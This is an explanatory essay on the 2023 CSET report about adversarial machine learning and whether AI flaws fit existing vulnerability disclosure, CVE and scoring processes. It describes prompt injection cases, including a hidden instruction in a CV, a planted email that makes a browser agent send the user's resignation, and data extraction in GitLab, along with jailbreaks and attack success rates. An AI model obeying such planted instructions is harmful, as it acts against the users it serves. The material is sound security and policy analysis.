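# Treating AI vulnerabilities like software vulnerabilities: the 2023 CSET report on adversarial machine learning

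## What does the report recommend, and how firmly?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how to attack machine learning systems and how to defend them. In April 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report by Musser, Lohn and colleagues on what companies and the US government should do about such attacks. The software industry already has routines for reporting, numbering, ranking and fixing security holes, and related laws have developed alongside them. Musser and colleagues argue that weaknesses in AI systems should go through the same routines and fall under the same laws, with adjustments, and that AI doesn't need a separate system.

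The report grew out of a July 2022 workshop that CSET ran with the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance at the Stanford Cyber Policy Center. CSET describes the attendees as industry people from cybersecurity and AI red-teaming (attacking a system to test it), academics in adversarial machine learning, legal specialists, and officials who oversee AI in government. Seventeen people signed the report, four of whom worked at CSET. The others included Jonathan Spring of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency; Christina Liaghati of MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the main public list of software vulnerabilities; Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft; Daniel Rohrer of NVIDIA; Mikel Rodriguez of DeepMind; and the lawyers James Dempsey, Brenda Leong and Mitt Regan. Some had changed jobs since the workshop, when Spring was an analyst at Carnegie Mellon's CERT Division and Rodriguez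 was a director at MITRE. The group had so many ties to the existing vulnerability system that it was perhaps always likely to favour extending it.

Dempsey had already made much of the case. In November 2021, Dempsey and Grotto proposed in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* that organisations amend or reinterpret their vulnerability disclosure policies, the rules under which outsiders may report security holes, to expressly cover training data, algorithms and models. A year earlier, Spring and three Carnegie Mellon colleagues had asked whether machine learning flaws could receive standard identifiers and severity scores, but made no strong recommendation. Dempsey and Grotto were just as unsure about identifiers and scores, but they saw no reason for disclosure to wait until that was settled. In *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*,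 Dempsey (2021) explained why the policies should name AI. They cover models in principle, because models are software, but people have treated AI as outside the usual rules for so long that many will not realise this unless the policies mention AI explicitly.

### The attacks

Four kinds of attack come up often in this field. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model err. In a well-known 2018 demonstration, researchers stuck a few pieces of tape on a stop sign, and a vision model read it as a 45 mph speed limit. In data poisoning, an attacker slips material into the data that a model learns from. The usual example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users had posting racist tweets within hours of its launch. In membership inference, an attacker queries a trained model to find out whether its training data included a particular record, such as a patient's file. In model extraction,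 an attacker collects enough of a model's answers to train a working copy, then searches the copy for inputs that will fool the original.

Dempsey and Grotto sort attacks on AI systems by whether they harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three properties that security practitioners have always tried to protect. Membership inference breaches confidentiality. Poisoning and adversarial examples damage integrity, and an operator who stops trusting a system's outputs may switch it off, which reduces availability. That AI attacks fit these categories is their main reason for arguing that AI flaws already belong to ordinary security practice.

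The list is now dated. ChatGPT came out four months after the workshop, and Musser and colleagues discuss jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to produce what its developer's rules forbid) in an endnote.

### How a software vulnerability normally gets handled

The standard practice is coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon, breaks it into six phases:

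1. A researcher discovers a vulnerability.
2. The researcher reports it to the vendor, or to a go-between such as CERT/CC if necessary.
3. The vendor checks that the report is accurate and ranks it against the others in the queue.
4. The vendor develops and tests a remedy, ideally a patch.
5. The parties publish the vulnerability together with the remedy.
6. The organisations that run the product install the remedy.

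Until the fifth phase the researcher normally keeps quiet, because early publication would show attackers a hole that nobody can yet close.

The vulnerability also receives an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, so that everyone knows they are discussing the same one. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) gives this task to CVE Numbering Authorities, organisations that may assign identifiers within a stated scope. The authority is often the vendor, which has the right of first refusal over its own products and so has a large say, though not the final one, in what counts as a vulnerability in them. If a vulnerability is already public and the vendor declines to assign an identifier or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising body decides whether the vulnerability qualifies and, if so, directs another authority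 to assign one.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. In current versions, 7.0 or more is high and 9.0 or more is critical. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US standards agency NIST, warns that CVSS does not measure risk. A critical vulnerability in a machine that no attacker can reach may matter less to its owner than a medium one in a public website.

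The systems for tracking software vulnerabilities are under much more strain than when the workshop met. In 2021, Dempsey and Grotto put the number of new CVEs at about 18,000 a year. The count for 2026 had passed 100,000 by 18 November (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026), and O'Flaherty attributes the surge to AI-assisted research in *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026). In April, NIST (2026) stopped trying to add severity scores and product details to every entry in its National Vulnerability Database, and now adds them only to entries that meet its priority criteria.

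### What the report means by an AI vulnerability

Musser and colleagues borrow CERT's definition of a vulnerability as any set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, even an unstated one. The cause can be a software defect, a design decision or an unexpected interaction between systems. A model can therefore be vulnerable even if it works exactly as its developers trained it to.

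The report also distinguishes the AI model, which is only the parameters produced by training, from the AI system, which is the model plus the software, sensors, logical rules and hardware around it. An AI vulnerability is a vulnerability in the system, and it may arise from the mathematics of the model or from the way the model interacts with other components.

### The eleven recommendations

The recommendations cover four topics, and the first, extending traditional cybersecurity, contains the main thesis. In Recommendation 1.1, Musser and colleagues ask organisations that build or deploy AI models to use a risk management framework that addresses security throughout the system's life. Security teams already use such frameworks, but the authors expect AI to change the resulting decisions. Retraining a model to remove a flaw may cost too much, make the model worse at its ordinary work, or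 introduce new flaws. Often the realistic choice is between taking the system offline and mitigation, which makes an attack less likely or less damaging without removing the flaw. Taking one model out of a complex system can also have effects that are hard to predict. An organisation therefore has to decide where the model is safe to use, which other safeguards could compensate for its weaknesses, and how much performance to give up for security. The authors also want it to consider the people affected by the model's decisions as well as its customers, and to look for ways to involve those affected during development.

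Recommendation 1.2 is that researchers, security practitioners and AI organisations should "actively experiment with extending existing cybersecurity processes" (CVD, CVE and CVSS) to AI vulnerabilities. Workshop participants agreed that these processes are "likely broad enough for managing many types of AI vulnerabilities". They recognised that AI vulnerabilities depend on training data, resist patching, vary between versions of a model and are hard to define, but did not think these differences from ordinary vulnerabilities justified a separate set of processes. The authors add that most security staff lack the skills to judge an AI vulnerability, so an organisation should not simply hand the work to its existing team without training and money. The CVE Program has since moved in the same direction on one narrow point. Its rules, in force since August 2024, forbid numbering authorities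 from deciding whether to assign an identifier solely on the basis that a product uses AI.

Recommendation 1.3, however, asks people in adversarial machine learning to consult those who work on AI bias and robustness, because several participants thought that AI vulnerabilities resemble algorithmic bias, in some important respects, more than they resemble software bugs. Fairness researchers have spent years studying how poor data and bad design choices lead to models that hurt people. There was already some exchange between the fields. In 2021 Twitter ran a bounty programme for algorithmic bias, modelled on the rewards companies pay for security bugs, and Rumman Chowdhury, who helped to launch it, is one of the report's authors. If AI vulnerabilities do closely resemble bias, a process designed for software bugs will miss part of the problem, and Musser and colleagues do not say how much.

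The second topic is information sharing and organisational culture. In Recommendation 2.1, the authors call for organisations that deploy AI to set up ways to share information about attacks. Most of what anyone knew in 2022 came from academic work, security companies and firms' internal red teams. An organisation that noticed a real attack had no trusted, protected forum for reporting it, and several participants from industry and government said they would welcome regular exchanges. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, could not serve this purpose because it relies on public reports and deals mostly with malfunction and misuse. Some participants added that AI flaws attract so much attention that a company may prefer not to look for them. The authors do not prescribe how organisations should share information, and the options range from informal meetings to a formal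 repository. Without some such arrangement, they expect the problem to go mostly unnoticed until long after attackers have succeeded.

Recommendation 2.2 calls for a culture of security at every stage of development, partly for technical reasons. Many machine learning libraries are optimised by default for speed and small performance gains, and their standard image-processing functions leave models open to manipulation. A team that discovers this after training cannot easily switch to safer functions without substantial retraining.

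Recommendation 2.3, which says that developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems "must prioritize transparency", is the only one of the eleven to use the word "must". High-risk systems are those that automate or influence socially sensitive decisions, such as decisions about housing, credit, jobs or healthcare. The authors reason that people should assume these models have vulnerabilities, many of them difficult or impossible to patch, and that the people affected have an interest in knowing this. Their specific proposals are milder than "must" suggests. A minimum standard might require generally telling people when a high-risk model is being applied to them. Many participants also wanted designers to disclose important trade-offs, such as accepting weaker security for better performance. Beyond that, participants disagreed, and many insisted that transparency should not mean publishing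 every vulnerability.

The recommendations on the third topic, the law, are restrained. Recommendation 3.1 is that US agencies with authority over cybersecurity should clarify how AI fits within that authority and draw up minimum security standards, since Musser and colleagues found the existing guidance vague. Recommendation 3.2 is that anti-hacking laws do not need to be amended "at this time", because a new offence of "AI hacking" could easily be too broad and other laws probably cover malicious attacks already.

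The fourth topic is research. Recommendation 4.1 is that adversarial machine learning researchers and security practitioners work together more closely. By some counts the field made up less than 1 percent of academic AI research, and much of it assumed unlikely attackers, such as one who can change individual pixels in an image before the model receives it. Recommendation 4.2 is for public funding of AI security research, including open-source tools. One participant said that putting a model into a product takes two lines of code, while defending it can take hundreds. Recommendation 4.3 is for government to provide test beds or audits as well as standards, because a developer cannot determine from general standards whether a particular model is secure. The report's precedent is NIST's voluntary testing programme for facial recognition.

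### How much commitment stands behind them

Musser and colleagues say that a majority of the workshop's participants endorsed the recommendations, but they give no vote counts. They add that individual authors hold a wide range of views and do not necessarily endorse each recommendation. The workshop reached no agreement on some matters, including whether the usual period of secrecy still makes sense for a flaw that has no patch. Participants generally avoided calling for sweeping legal or regulatory change.

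CSET's one-page *Summary of Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* drops some of this caution. Its central finding is that existing processes "can be extended to handle AI vulnerabilities", without the report's qualifiers "likely" and "many types". Someone who reads only the summary will think the finding is firmer than it is in the report.

They had good reason to hedge, because there was very little evidence. In September 2022 they knew of only one CVE entry in the National Vulnerability Database that discussed a vulnerability in a machine learning model. An attacker could extract a copy of the spam-scoring model in Proofpoint's email filter and use it to get past the original. Dempsey and Grotto had listed several more CVEs a year earlier, but under the broader category "ML-related", which included vulnerabilities in machine learning platforms such as TensorFlow. The count of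 one covers only flaws in models, and AI systems as a whole had more.

Reports of real attacks were just as scarce. MITRE's collection of attacks on AI held 15 case studies, and only the Tay episode resembled a standard type of attack carried out in the wild. The AI Incident Database marked four incidents as deliberate. One was clearly malicious data poisoning of an image search. The others were the 2010 "flash crash" in the stock market, where the intent was uncertain; a blockchain security case that did not involve AI; and a deepfake that its makers had published as a warning about deepfakes.

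Musser and colleagues think MITRE's list was probably a severe undercount, since companies do not like to draw attention to successful attacks on their products. That is plausible, but the 2022 counts would have looked much the same if few people had yet bothered to attack deep learning systems.

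## Where does the comparison with software vulnerabilities hold, and where does it fail?

Musser and colleagues compare AI vulnerabilities with "traditional software vulnerabilities", a term they use fairly narrowly for flaws in operating systems, desktop and server programs, and phone apps, which most security staff deal with. They find four differences. A weakness in a model comes from its training data and training algorithm together. Patching it may require retraining or be impossible. It may be short-lived or exist in only some copies of the model. And people often disagree about whether it is a vulnerability at all.

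Thirteen months earlier, CSET researchers Lohn and Hoffman (2022) had also listed four differences in *Securing AI*. Lohn later helped organise the workshop, and the two lists unsurprisingly overlap, with both covering patching and variation between copies. Lohn and Hoffman do not discuss what counts as a vulnerability, but they add that many AI systems will be inherently vulnerable because vendors cannot or will not fix them, and that published attacks seldom work well outside the laboratory.

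### Weaknesses that nobody wrote

An ordinary bug is usually a programmer's mistake in the code. But an algorithm, not a programmer, sets a model's parameters, adjusting them until they fit the training examples. The same algorithm can therefore produce different weaknesses from different data, and developers often can't predict which ones until training is over. Even then, they can't test every possible input.

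A model can be vulnerable without containing any mistake. For example, a simple classifier might multiply each of 1,000 input numbers by a weight of either +0.02 or −0.02, add up the results, and answer "yes" if the total is above zero. An item that scores +0.6 gets a "yes". An attacker then shifts every input by 0.05, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each shift lowers the score by only 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, but together the 1,000 shifts lower it by 1.0, to −0.4, and the answer changes to "no".

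Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.03, because shifts in random directions mostly cancel out. A tester who fed the classifier noisy data would conclude that it was robust. In a 2014 paper that Musser and colleagues cite, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made the general argument that the attacker's total effect grows with the number of inputs, even though the change to each one stays tiny.

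A software program is missing a bounds check if, for example, it sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a name and copies in whatever the user types without checking the length. A longer entry spills into the neighbouring memory, where an attacker may be able to overwrite something that controls the program. The programmer can fix this by adding one line that rejects anything over 64 bytes, and the fix doesn't affect users with shorter names.

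The classifier has no such line to correct, because no single weight is wrong. Halving all the weights doesn't help, since the item then scores +0.3 and the attack lowers it by 0.5. The developer needs a different set of weights, one that puts genuine items further from zero relative to the size of the weights. Whether such a set exists, and how accurate it would be, depends on the data, and the developer can only find out by training again.

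The example is heavily simplified. It makes the attack easier by assuming that the attacker knows every weight and can alter every input. It takes the weights as given, so it doesn't show how the data produced them. Deep networks are not linear, so an attacker has to work out the right direction separately for each item. The example also makes defense too easy, because anyone can calculate that this item withstands shifts of just under 0.03, while such an exact figure usually can't be calculated for a large network. Words can't be shifted by 0.05, so the arithmetic is a poor guide to chatbots.

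### What a patch can do

Musser and colleagues want people to distinguish between patching, remediation and mitigation. Patching changes the software so that the vulnerability is gone. Remediation includes patching, but also taking the system out of service. Mitigation leaves the vulnerability in place. Machine learning engineers generally don't make these distinctions, and the authors think this leads to misunderstandings with security staff.

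Patching a model usually means retraining it until the weakness has disappeared, but even that is hard to define. Musser and colleagues cite research in which meeting a formal definition of a patch did not guarantee that the vulnerability was gone.

Fixing a model can require extensive retraining and make it less accurate, as Lohn and Hoffman's examples show. In one competition to harden image classifiers against subtle noise, the winning entry needed extra training on more than a billion images, and its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent. The same kinds of alteration still fooled it more than half the time. When OpenAI found a bug affecting GPT-3, then its leading model, it decided that the bug did not justify an estimated $4.6 million of retraining. Defences can also work against each other. One that makes it harder to hide a tank in an image may make it easier to fool the model into detecting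 a tank that isn't there, so a customer may be right to refuse a patch.

### One copy or all of them

Some companies retrain their models continually on new data, so an attack or defence that works this week may fail next week. Other companies send out a central model and let each device fine-tune it, or train it a little further, on local data. Lohn and Hoffman use the example of a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner's face. If the model adapts to each owner, an image that fools one phone may not fool another.

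Security teams rely on every customer with a given version of ordinary software having the same file, which they can check against a digital fingerprint the vendor publishes. They can list the machines that run the vulnerable version, install the patch and know that they have finished. When models are individually tuned, teams can't tell from the version number alone which users are vulnerable, and one patch may not work for all of them.

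The difference matters less for today's chatbots than for the systems Lohn and Hoffman had in mind, because many people use the same model on the vendor's servers, and the vendor can replace it for everyone at once.

### Sunglasses

Musser and colleagues use sunglasses to illustrate how hard it is to separate an attack from ordinary behaviour. If a man in sunglasses walks past a camera and the face recognition system fails to identify him, he may be trying to evade it, or he may be wearing them because it is sunny. The input and the error are the same in both cases.

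The CSET report defines a vulnerability by whether someone can violate a security policy, which helps up to a point. When a face recognition model fails to recognize someone at an office door, an employee is locked out, which is a nuisance. The same failure at a checkpoint looking for wanted people lets one of them through. Only the checkpoint has a security problem, even if both use the same model, so an engineer can't tell whether a model has a vulnerability by examining the model alone.

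Musser and colleagues concede that software has borderline cases too, and that the usual solution is to defer to the product's owner. With AI, it may be unclear who the owner is. One organisation may own the base model, another the fine-tuned version, and a third a patent on the training algorithm. They liken this to the supply chain problems that security teams already have with software built from other people's components.

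### Ordinary bugs around the model

The comparison holds best for the software that loads, serves or connects a model. Some file formats for saving models, including Python's widely used pickle format, can contain commands as well as numbers, and a program that opens such a file may run them. An attacker who gets a company to download a doctored model can take over the computer that loads it. Companies can prevent this by using a format that holds only numbers or a loader that blocks commands. Either fix works equally well on every machine and doesn't reduce the model's accuracy or require retraining.

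This is an ordinary software bug, as is a model server answering requests without checking who sent them. Lohn and Hoffman include such flaws among the ways to attack machine learning, and the TensorFlow vulnerabilities that Dempsey and Grotto listed in 2021 are of the same kind. None of the four differences applies strongly to these flaws.

Other weaknesses fall in between, in how a model works with the other parts of a system. Musser and colleagues expected these to be easier to patch, for example by filtering inputs, but that now looks optimistic for language models.

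### Can anyone fix prompt injection?

In prompt injection, an attacker places text in a language model's input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of recruitment software that uses a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a line in their CV instructing the model to approve it for interview, and the model approves it.

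In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C calls it dangerous to treat prompt injection as a new version of SQL injection, as many security specialists do. SQL injection is a flaw nearly 30 years old in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the website's command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent. A model receives the operator's instructions and a document, such as a CV, as a single run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can label the CV as data or train the model to give priority to the operator, but these measures only make the model less likely to obey instructions in the CV. Filters that block known phrases are weaker still,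 because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C sees a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

Musser and colleagues came close to this point in a 2023 endnote, where they wrote that the usual tactics for keeping input separate from code don't generally seem to work for AI vulnerabilities.

David C prefers another comparison from ordinary security, the "confused deputy", which is a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. Engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but David C regards language models as "inherently confusable" and therefore recommends limiting what they can do. A model that reads email from strangers should have no more access than a stranger would. Developers should restrict the model's actions with fixed rules enforced outside it, and log enough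 to notice failed attacks. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong tool. Security engineers have worked this way for decades, so ordinary security practice can still cover AI despite the trouble with the SQL comparison, but developers should not expect a complete fix.

Two weeks later, OpenAI took much the same view of its own product in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent that can click and type for the user. In one internal test, a planted email caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the model against this kind of attack and delivered it to every Atlas user as part of a security update. The company describes its work as finding and patching exploits, but the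 update was a mitigation in Musser and colleagues' terms, since OpenAI also writes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

Still, retraining is no longer the obstacle that Lohn and Hoffman described. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the company has trained each production model since GPT-5.3 against automated attackers. One class of attack succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary capability, whereas the image classifier lost 17 points of accuracy.

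Attack success rates have continued to fall. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the share of indirect injections (those hidden in third-party material) that the model resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. In tests by the security firm Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 percent for Astra and 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Opus 5 did better on some measures. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, no attack on Opus 5's browser agents succeeded in 129 test scenarios, and the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 2.0 percent in a Gray Swan test.

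No successes in 129 trials is the best evidence that prompt injection might be solvable, but it is statistically compatible with a true rate of around 2 percent, and attackers don't choose their targets at random. Results for an older model, Opus 4.6, show how much the setting matters. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, described a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed to get an agent running on that model to leak a secret. Yet in figures that VentureBeat took from the model's system card, an attack that failed 200 times out of 200 in a restricted coding environment succeeded on 17.8 percent of first attempts when the model was operating a graphical interface. By the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with safeguards on.

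Training on more attacks doesn't always make agents safer either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reported a case where it made them easier to hijack. A large collection may contain the same attack many times.

These numbers don't refute David C's argument, which is about guarantees. An agent that resists 99.79 percent of attacks like those in OpenAI's test would still let through about two in every thousand, whereas a parameterised query lets none through. Whether two in a thousand is acceptable depends on what the agent can do. Willison is impressed by the recent progress but still advises against any deployment in which an injection could cause irreversible damage. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Ariel Fogel of the software security group OWASP was still calling prompt injection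 an "unresolved problem" in June 2026.

### Are the attacks still brittle, and who has to deal with them?

Lohn and Hoffman thought in 2022 that attacks on machine learning were more useful as warnings than as weapons. Their example was a pattern painted on a missile launcher to hide it from an image recognition system. The pattern has to work from every angle and in every light, because the system can identify the launcher from a single clear frame. They therefore recommended that researchers publish working attacks more freely, so that users could test their own tuned copies of a model.

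That reasoning doesn't transfer well to language models. Text reaches the model just as the attacker wrote it, without bad lighting or camera noise, and an attacker who fails can often try again easily. OpenAI had its automated attacker practise on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in the company's office and then attack the real one. The attacker achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. In a separate test on GPT-5.1, it succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human testers. Attacks are still brittle in one way, because one that works against this year's model may well fail against the next.

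Lohn and Hoffman also predicted that responsibility would shift from vendors to users, because a vendor that can't secure its product leaves the customer to decide how much risk to take. This has partly happened. OpenAI advises people to keep the Atlas agent logged out of websites where possible, carefully check its confirmation requests, and give it narrow instructions. But only the vendor can retrain a model that runs on its own servers, and vendors have done a lot of this retraining. David C's advice is aimed mostly at developers who build products on someone else's model, a group Lohn and Hoffman hardly discuss. These developers decide which tools the model can reach, and so how much harm an injection can do.

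### Software that nobody patches either

Defenders of the comparison can reply that the contrast with AI relies on an idealised picture of software. Musser and colleagues note that system administrators already leave vulnerable machines online when patching would be difficult or slow. They also claim their four differences only for common kinds of software, and leave open whether hardware, industrial control systems and other technologies differ from AI in the same ways. Lohn and Hoffman cite Spectre and Meltdown, hardware flaws whose fixes came slowly and made machines run slower. They also cite the 2017 WannaCry attack, in which Britain's National Health Service was badly exposed because it relied on old Windows XP systems that had no patch for a known vulnerability.

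The reply is right that security teams can manage a flaw they can't remove. For years they have isolated old machines, restricted access to them and accepted slower computers, and they can take similar measures for a model.

The comparison is weaker as reassurance. WannaCry is an example of what can happen when an organisation leaves a vulnerability unpatched, and Lohn and Hoffman expected unpatched systems to be more common in AI than elsewhere. Administrators who put off a software patch can usually install it later, and a hospital running Windows XP could in principle have moved to a newer version. A company that lets a language model read its email can switch to a model that attackers fool less often, but no model is guaranteed to be immune.

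## Can the existing disclosure system handle AI flaws?

Coordinated disclosure keeps a vulnerability secret while the vendor works on a patch. Participants in the 2022 workshop disagreed about what to do when no patch is possible, as Musser and colleagues describe in an endnote. One thought an unpatchable flaw might call for more secrecy, because publishing it makes an attack more likely. Another thought secrecy is useful mainly because it encourages vendors to produce good patches, so if there will be no patch, users should hear about the flaw in time to protect themselves.

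The argument for secrecy assumes that attackers won't find the flaw on their own. That may be true of a weakness that took an expert months to find in a product few people can examine. It is much less likely for a chatbot that anyone can probe, and Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *FLARE-AI* that people already post many jailbreaks on social media. Secrecy about a flaw that can't be patched also has no natural end, so customers could keep buying the product for years without knowing about the flaw.

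The argument for telling users about a flaw holds only if they can do something about it. Once a company knows that planted text can hijack its email agent, it can cut off the agent's access to sensitive files. But a job applicant can do very little about a vulnerable model that processes their CV.

The two sides may partly mean different information. A general warning that email agents can be hijacked helps users and gives attackers almost no new information, while the exact wording that hijacks a particular product helps attackers much more than users. A researcher could publish the warning immediately and hold back the wording until the vendor has made the attack harder. OpenAI (2025) allows something like this in its policy on CVE identifiers. It asks researchers to keep quiet until "a solution or sufficient mitigation" is in place, so they can disclose a flaw before it is completely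 fixed, although the policy doesn't define "sufficient".

Workshop participants generally agreed that AI vulnerabilities strain some aspects of CVD, but they reached no consensus on whether or how to change it.

### What would the identifier belong to?

In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) examined what would happen if machine learning flaws received CVE identifiers. They considered both the algorithms that produce models and the trained models.

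A CVE identifier usually refers to a flaw in particular versions of a product, such as "3.2.9 and earlier". If the flaw is in a protocol that many products implement, and there is no secure way to use that protocol, the CVE rules assign a single identifier, which makes clear that the protocol's designers are responsible for the fix. CVE-2004-2761 is a precedent for algorithms. It covers a weakness in MD5, an old method of computing digital fingerprints. Spring and colleagues concluded that the rules of the time already allowed identifiers for machine learning algorithms, and that a trained model was "fairly clearly a product".

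The harder problem is who would act on the identifier. Nobody owns gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by adjusting their parameters step by step to reduce errors. Yet organisations treat CVE entries as a list of things to patch, and scanning tools match the software versions on a network against known CVEs. When US rules require civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which includes only flaws with CVE identifiers. An identifier for gradient descent could therefore give every agency that uses a neural network a task it could not finish.

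Spring and colleagues still saw some value in the idea, mainly for communication. Researchers had published more than 1,900 papers on adversarial machine learning since 2014, but had no clear way to reach the people who ran the systems. Shared identifiers might give the two groups a common way to refer to a problem.

Three of the four authors had already helped write a public notice about an AI flaw, VU#425163, which CERT/CC published in March 2020. It warns that attackers can find adversarial examples for any neural network classifier trained by gradient descent. In the cases CERT/CC knew of, finding them took between seconds and weeks of ordinary computing time. In one case, stickers on the road made a Tesla change lanes on a closed course.

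CERT/CC knew of no practical solution, but recommended training models on adversarial examples and surrounding them with other safeguards. The notice has CERT/CC's own number but no CVE identifier, and its severity fields are blank. CERT/CC didn't notify or list any vendors, because the notice doesn't describe a specific product. The notice was a reasonable public warning, but a security team couldn't match it to a particular machine or mark it as resolved. CERT/CC had also published the flaw without waiting for a patch, two years before the workshop argued about doing so. This was an easy case, because academics had been writing about the flaw for years and little was left to keep secret.

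The CVE Program has been trying to draw up clearer guidance. Its AI Working Group formed in August 2024, according to the security company Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*. The group suggested early on that a prompt injection that only evades detection should generally not receive a CVE, but that one that exposes personal data or causes another classic security failure could. When the group surveyed its members about specific cases, the answers were "surprisingly mixed", according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* for January 2025.

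By October 2025 the group had a draft playbook for organisations that release AI products. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record its view that most problems arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models. The board was still discussing whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. As of early December 2026, the programme does not appear to have published it in either form.

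### A flaw in GitLab and a jailbreak

CVE-2024-3303 shows that the existing system can work well. GitLab is a platform where teams store code and track their work. An outside researcher reported through its bug bounty programme that an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, a restricted entry in a project's task list. GitLab, which assigns CVE identifiers for its own products, reserved the number in April 2024 and published the record in February 2025.

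CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, gives the full record in *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. The flaw affected GitLab's enterprise edition from version 16.0 onwards, and GitLab fixed it in versions 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. GitLab rated its severity medium, at 6.4 out of 10. A successful attack could do serious damage, but it was complex and required an account and some action by another user.

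An administrator could deal with this by checking the version number and upgrading, without knowing anything about language models. The record has no explanation of how the fix works. GitLab presumably closed the route through which the private text leaked, since nobody knows how to make a model immune to injected instructions. That would be enough, because the security policy in question was about who may read a private issue.

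Other prompt injection records are less complete. CVE-2025-36730 describes a flaw in the AI coding tool Windsurf, where an attacker could hide instructions in the name of a file the tool would read. The record lists a vulnerable version but no fixed one.

Suppose a researcher finds a passage that gets chatbots from four companies to produce material their rules forbid. The companies don't share a product or a protocol, so no single company can fix the problem for all four. Each might retrain its model or add a filter on its own servers, and users wouldn't see a version number change. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that outsiders could no longer reproduce the problem once a company had done this.

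The researcher would also have to report the jailbreak four times. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when their models could plausibly have the same weakness. Researchers had repeatedly asked Longpre and colleagues where to report flaws that affected several developers. They often had to use several reporting systems, each of which required different information.

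It isn't clear that the jailbreak is a vulnerability. The attacker has violated the developer's content rules but hasn't read a private file or broken into an account. CERT's definition covers this only if those rules count as a security policy.

### How far should CVE reach?

Musser and colleagues would start with the existing processes and experiment to find where they need adjusting. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* (2025) is much more restrictive. Before a model receives a CVE, NVIDIA would ask whether it has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. For almost every known attack, NVIDIA answers no to both questions.

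If an attacker copies a model by querying it, for example, NVIDIA blames the application that allowed unlimited queries or returned too much detail. If a saved model runs malicious code when someone opens it, the CVE belongs to the framework that loaded the file. NVIDIA sees a possible exception for deliberate poisoning, where someone has planted a backdoor in a particular set of weights. Users could identify the poisoned file and stop using it, although NVIDIA thinks supply chain checks would often work better.

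The Proofpoint case from 2019 fits this approach. The attack copied a model, but the CVE names Proofpoint's email product, and according to Cattell and colleagues the mitigation was to limit the information the product returned. In another case they describe, researchers found a way past the AI malware detector made by the security company Cylance. CERT issued a notice, but the flaw never received a CVE.

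NVIDIA's second question is a good one, and VU#425163 shows what happens when the answer is no. The first is less convincing. NVIDIA argues that a fooled model still performs inference as designed, but a program with a missing bounds check also runs exactly the code its programmer wrote. CERT's definition depends on whether someone can violate a policy, which can happen even when a component works as designed. NVIDIA's approach also leaves application developers responsible for attacks they can limit but often can't prevent.

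OpenAI's policy covers technical vulnerabilities that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. Jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses are out of scope, and OpenAI asks people to report them through other channels. For flaws within scope, it generally assigns CVEs only to those in software it distributes, not to those on its own servers.

One practical reason for this is that customers can't patch OpenAI's servers, so they don't need identifiers to know what to patch. But this also means the public list will contain little about the security of ChatGPT, which runs mostly on those servers. Other vendors have occasionally issued CVEs for hosted services, so the system doesn't rule them out.

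### What vendors accept

The best evidence on current practice comes from *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), which looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies on the research firm Gartner's lists of AI products. Ninety-six companies, or 36 percent, had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability of any kind, and only 48, or 18 percent, mentioned AI issues. Just 8 percent of companies that provide models had no channel, compared with 68 percent of those selling data science and machine learning platforms.

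Companies among the other 82 percent may well accept reports about AI under a general policy, but a researcher couldn't be sure of that from reading the policy. This is why Dempsey wanted policies to mention AI explicitly.

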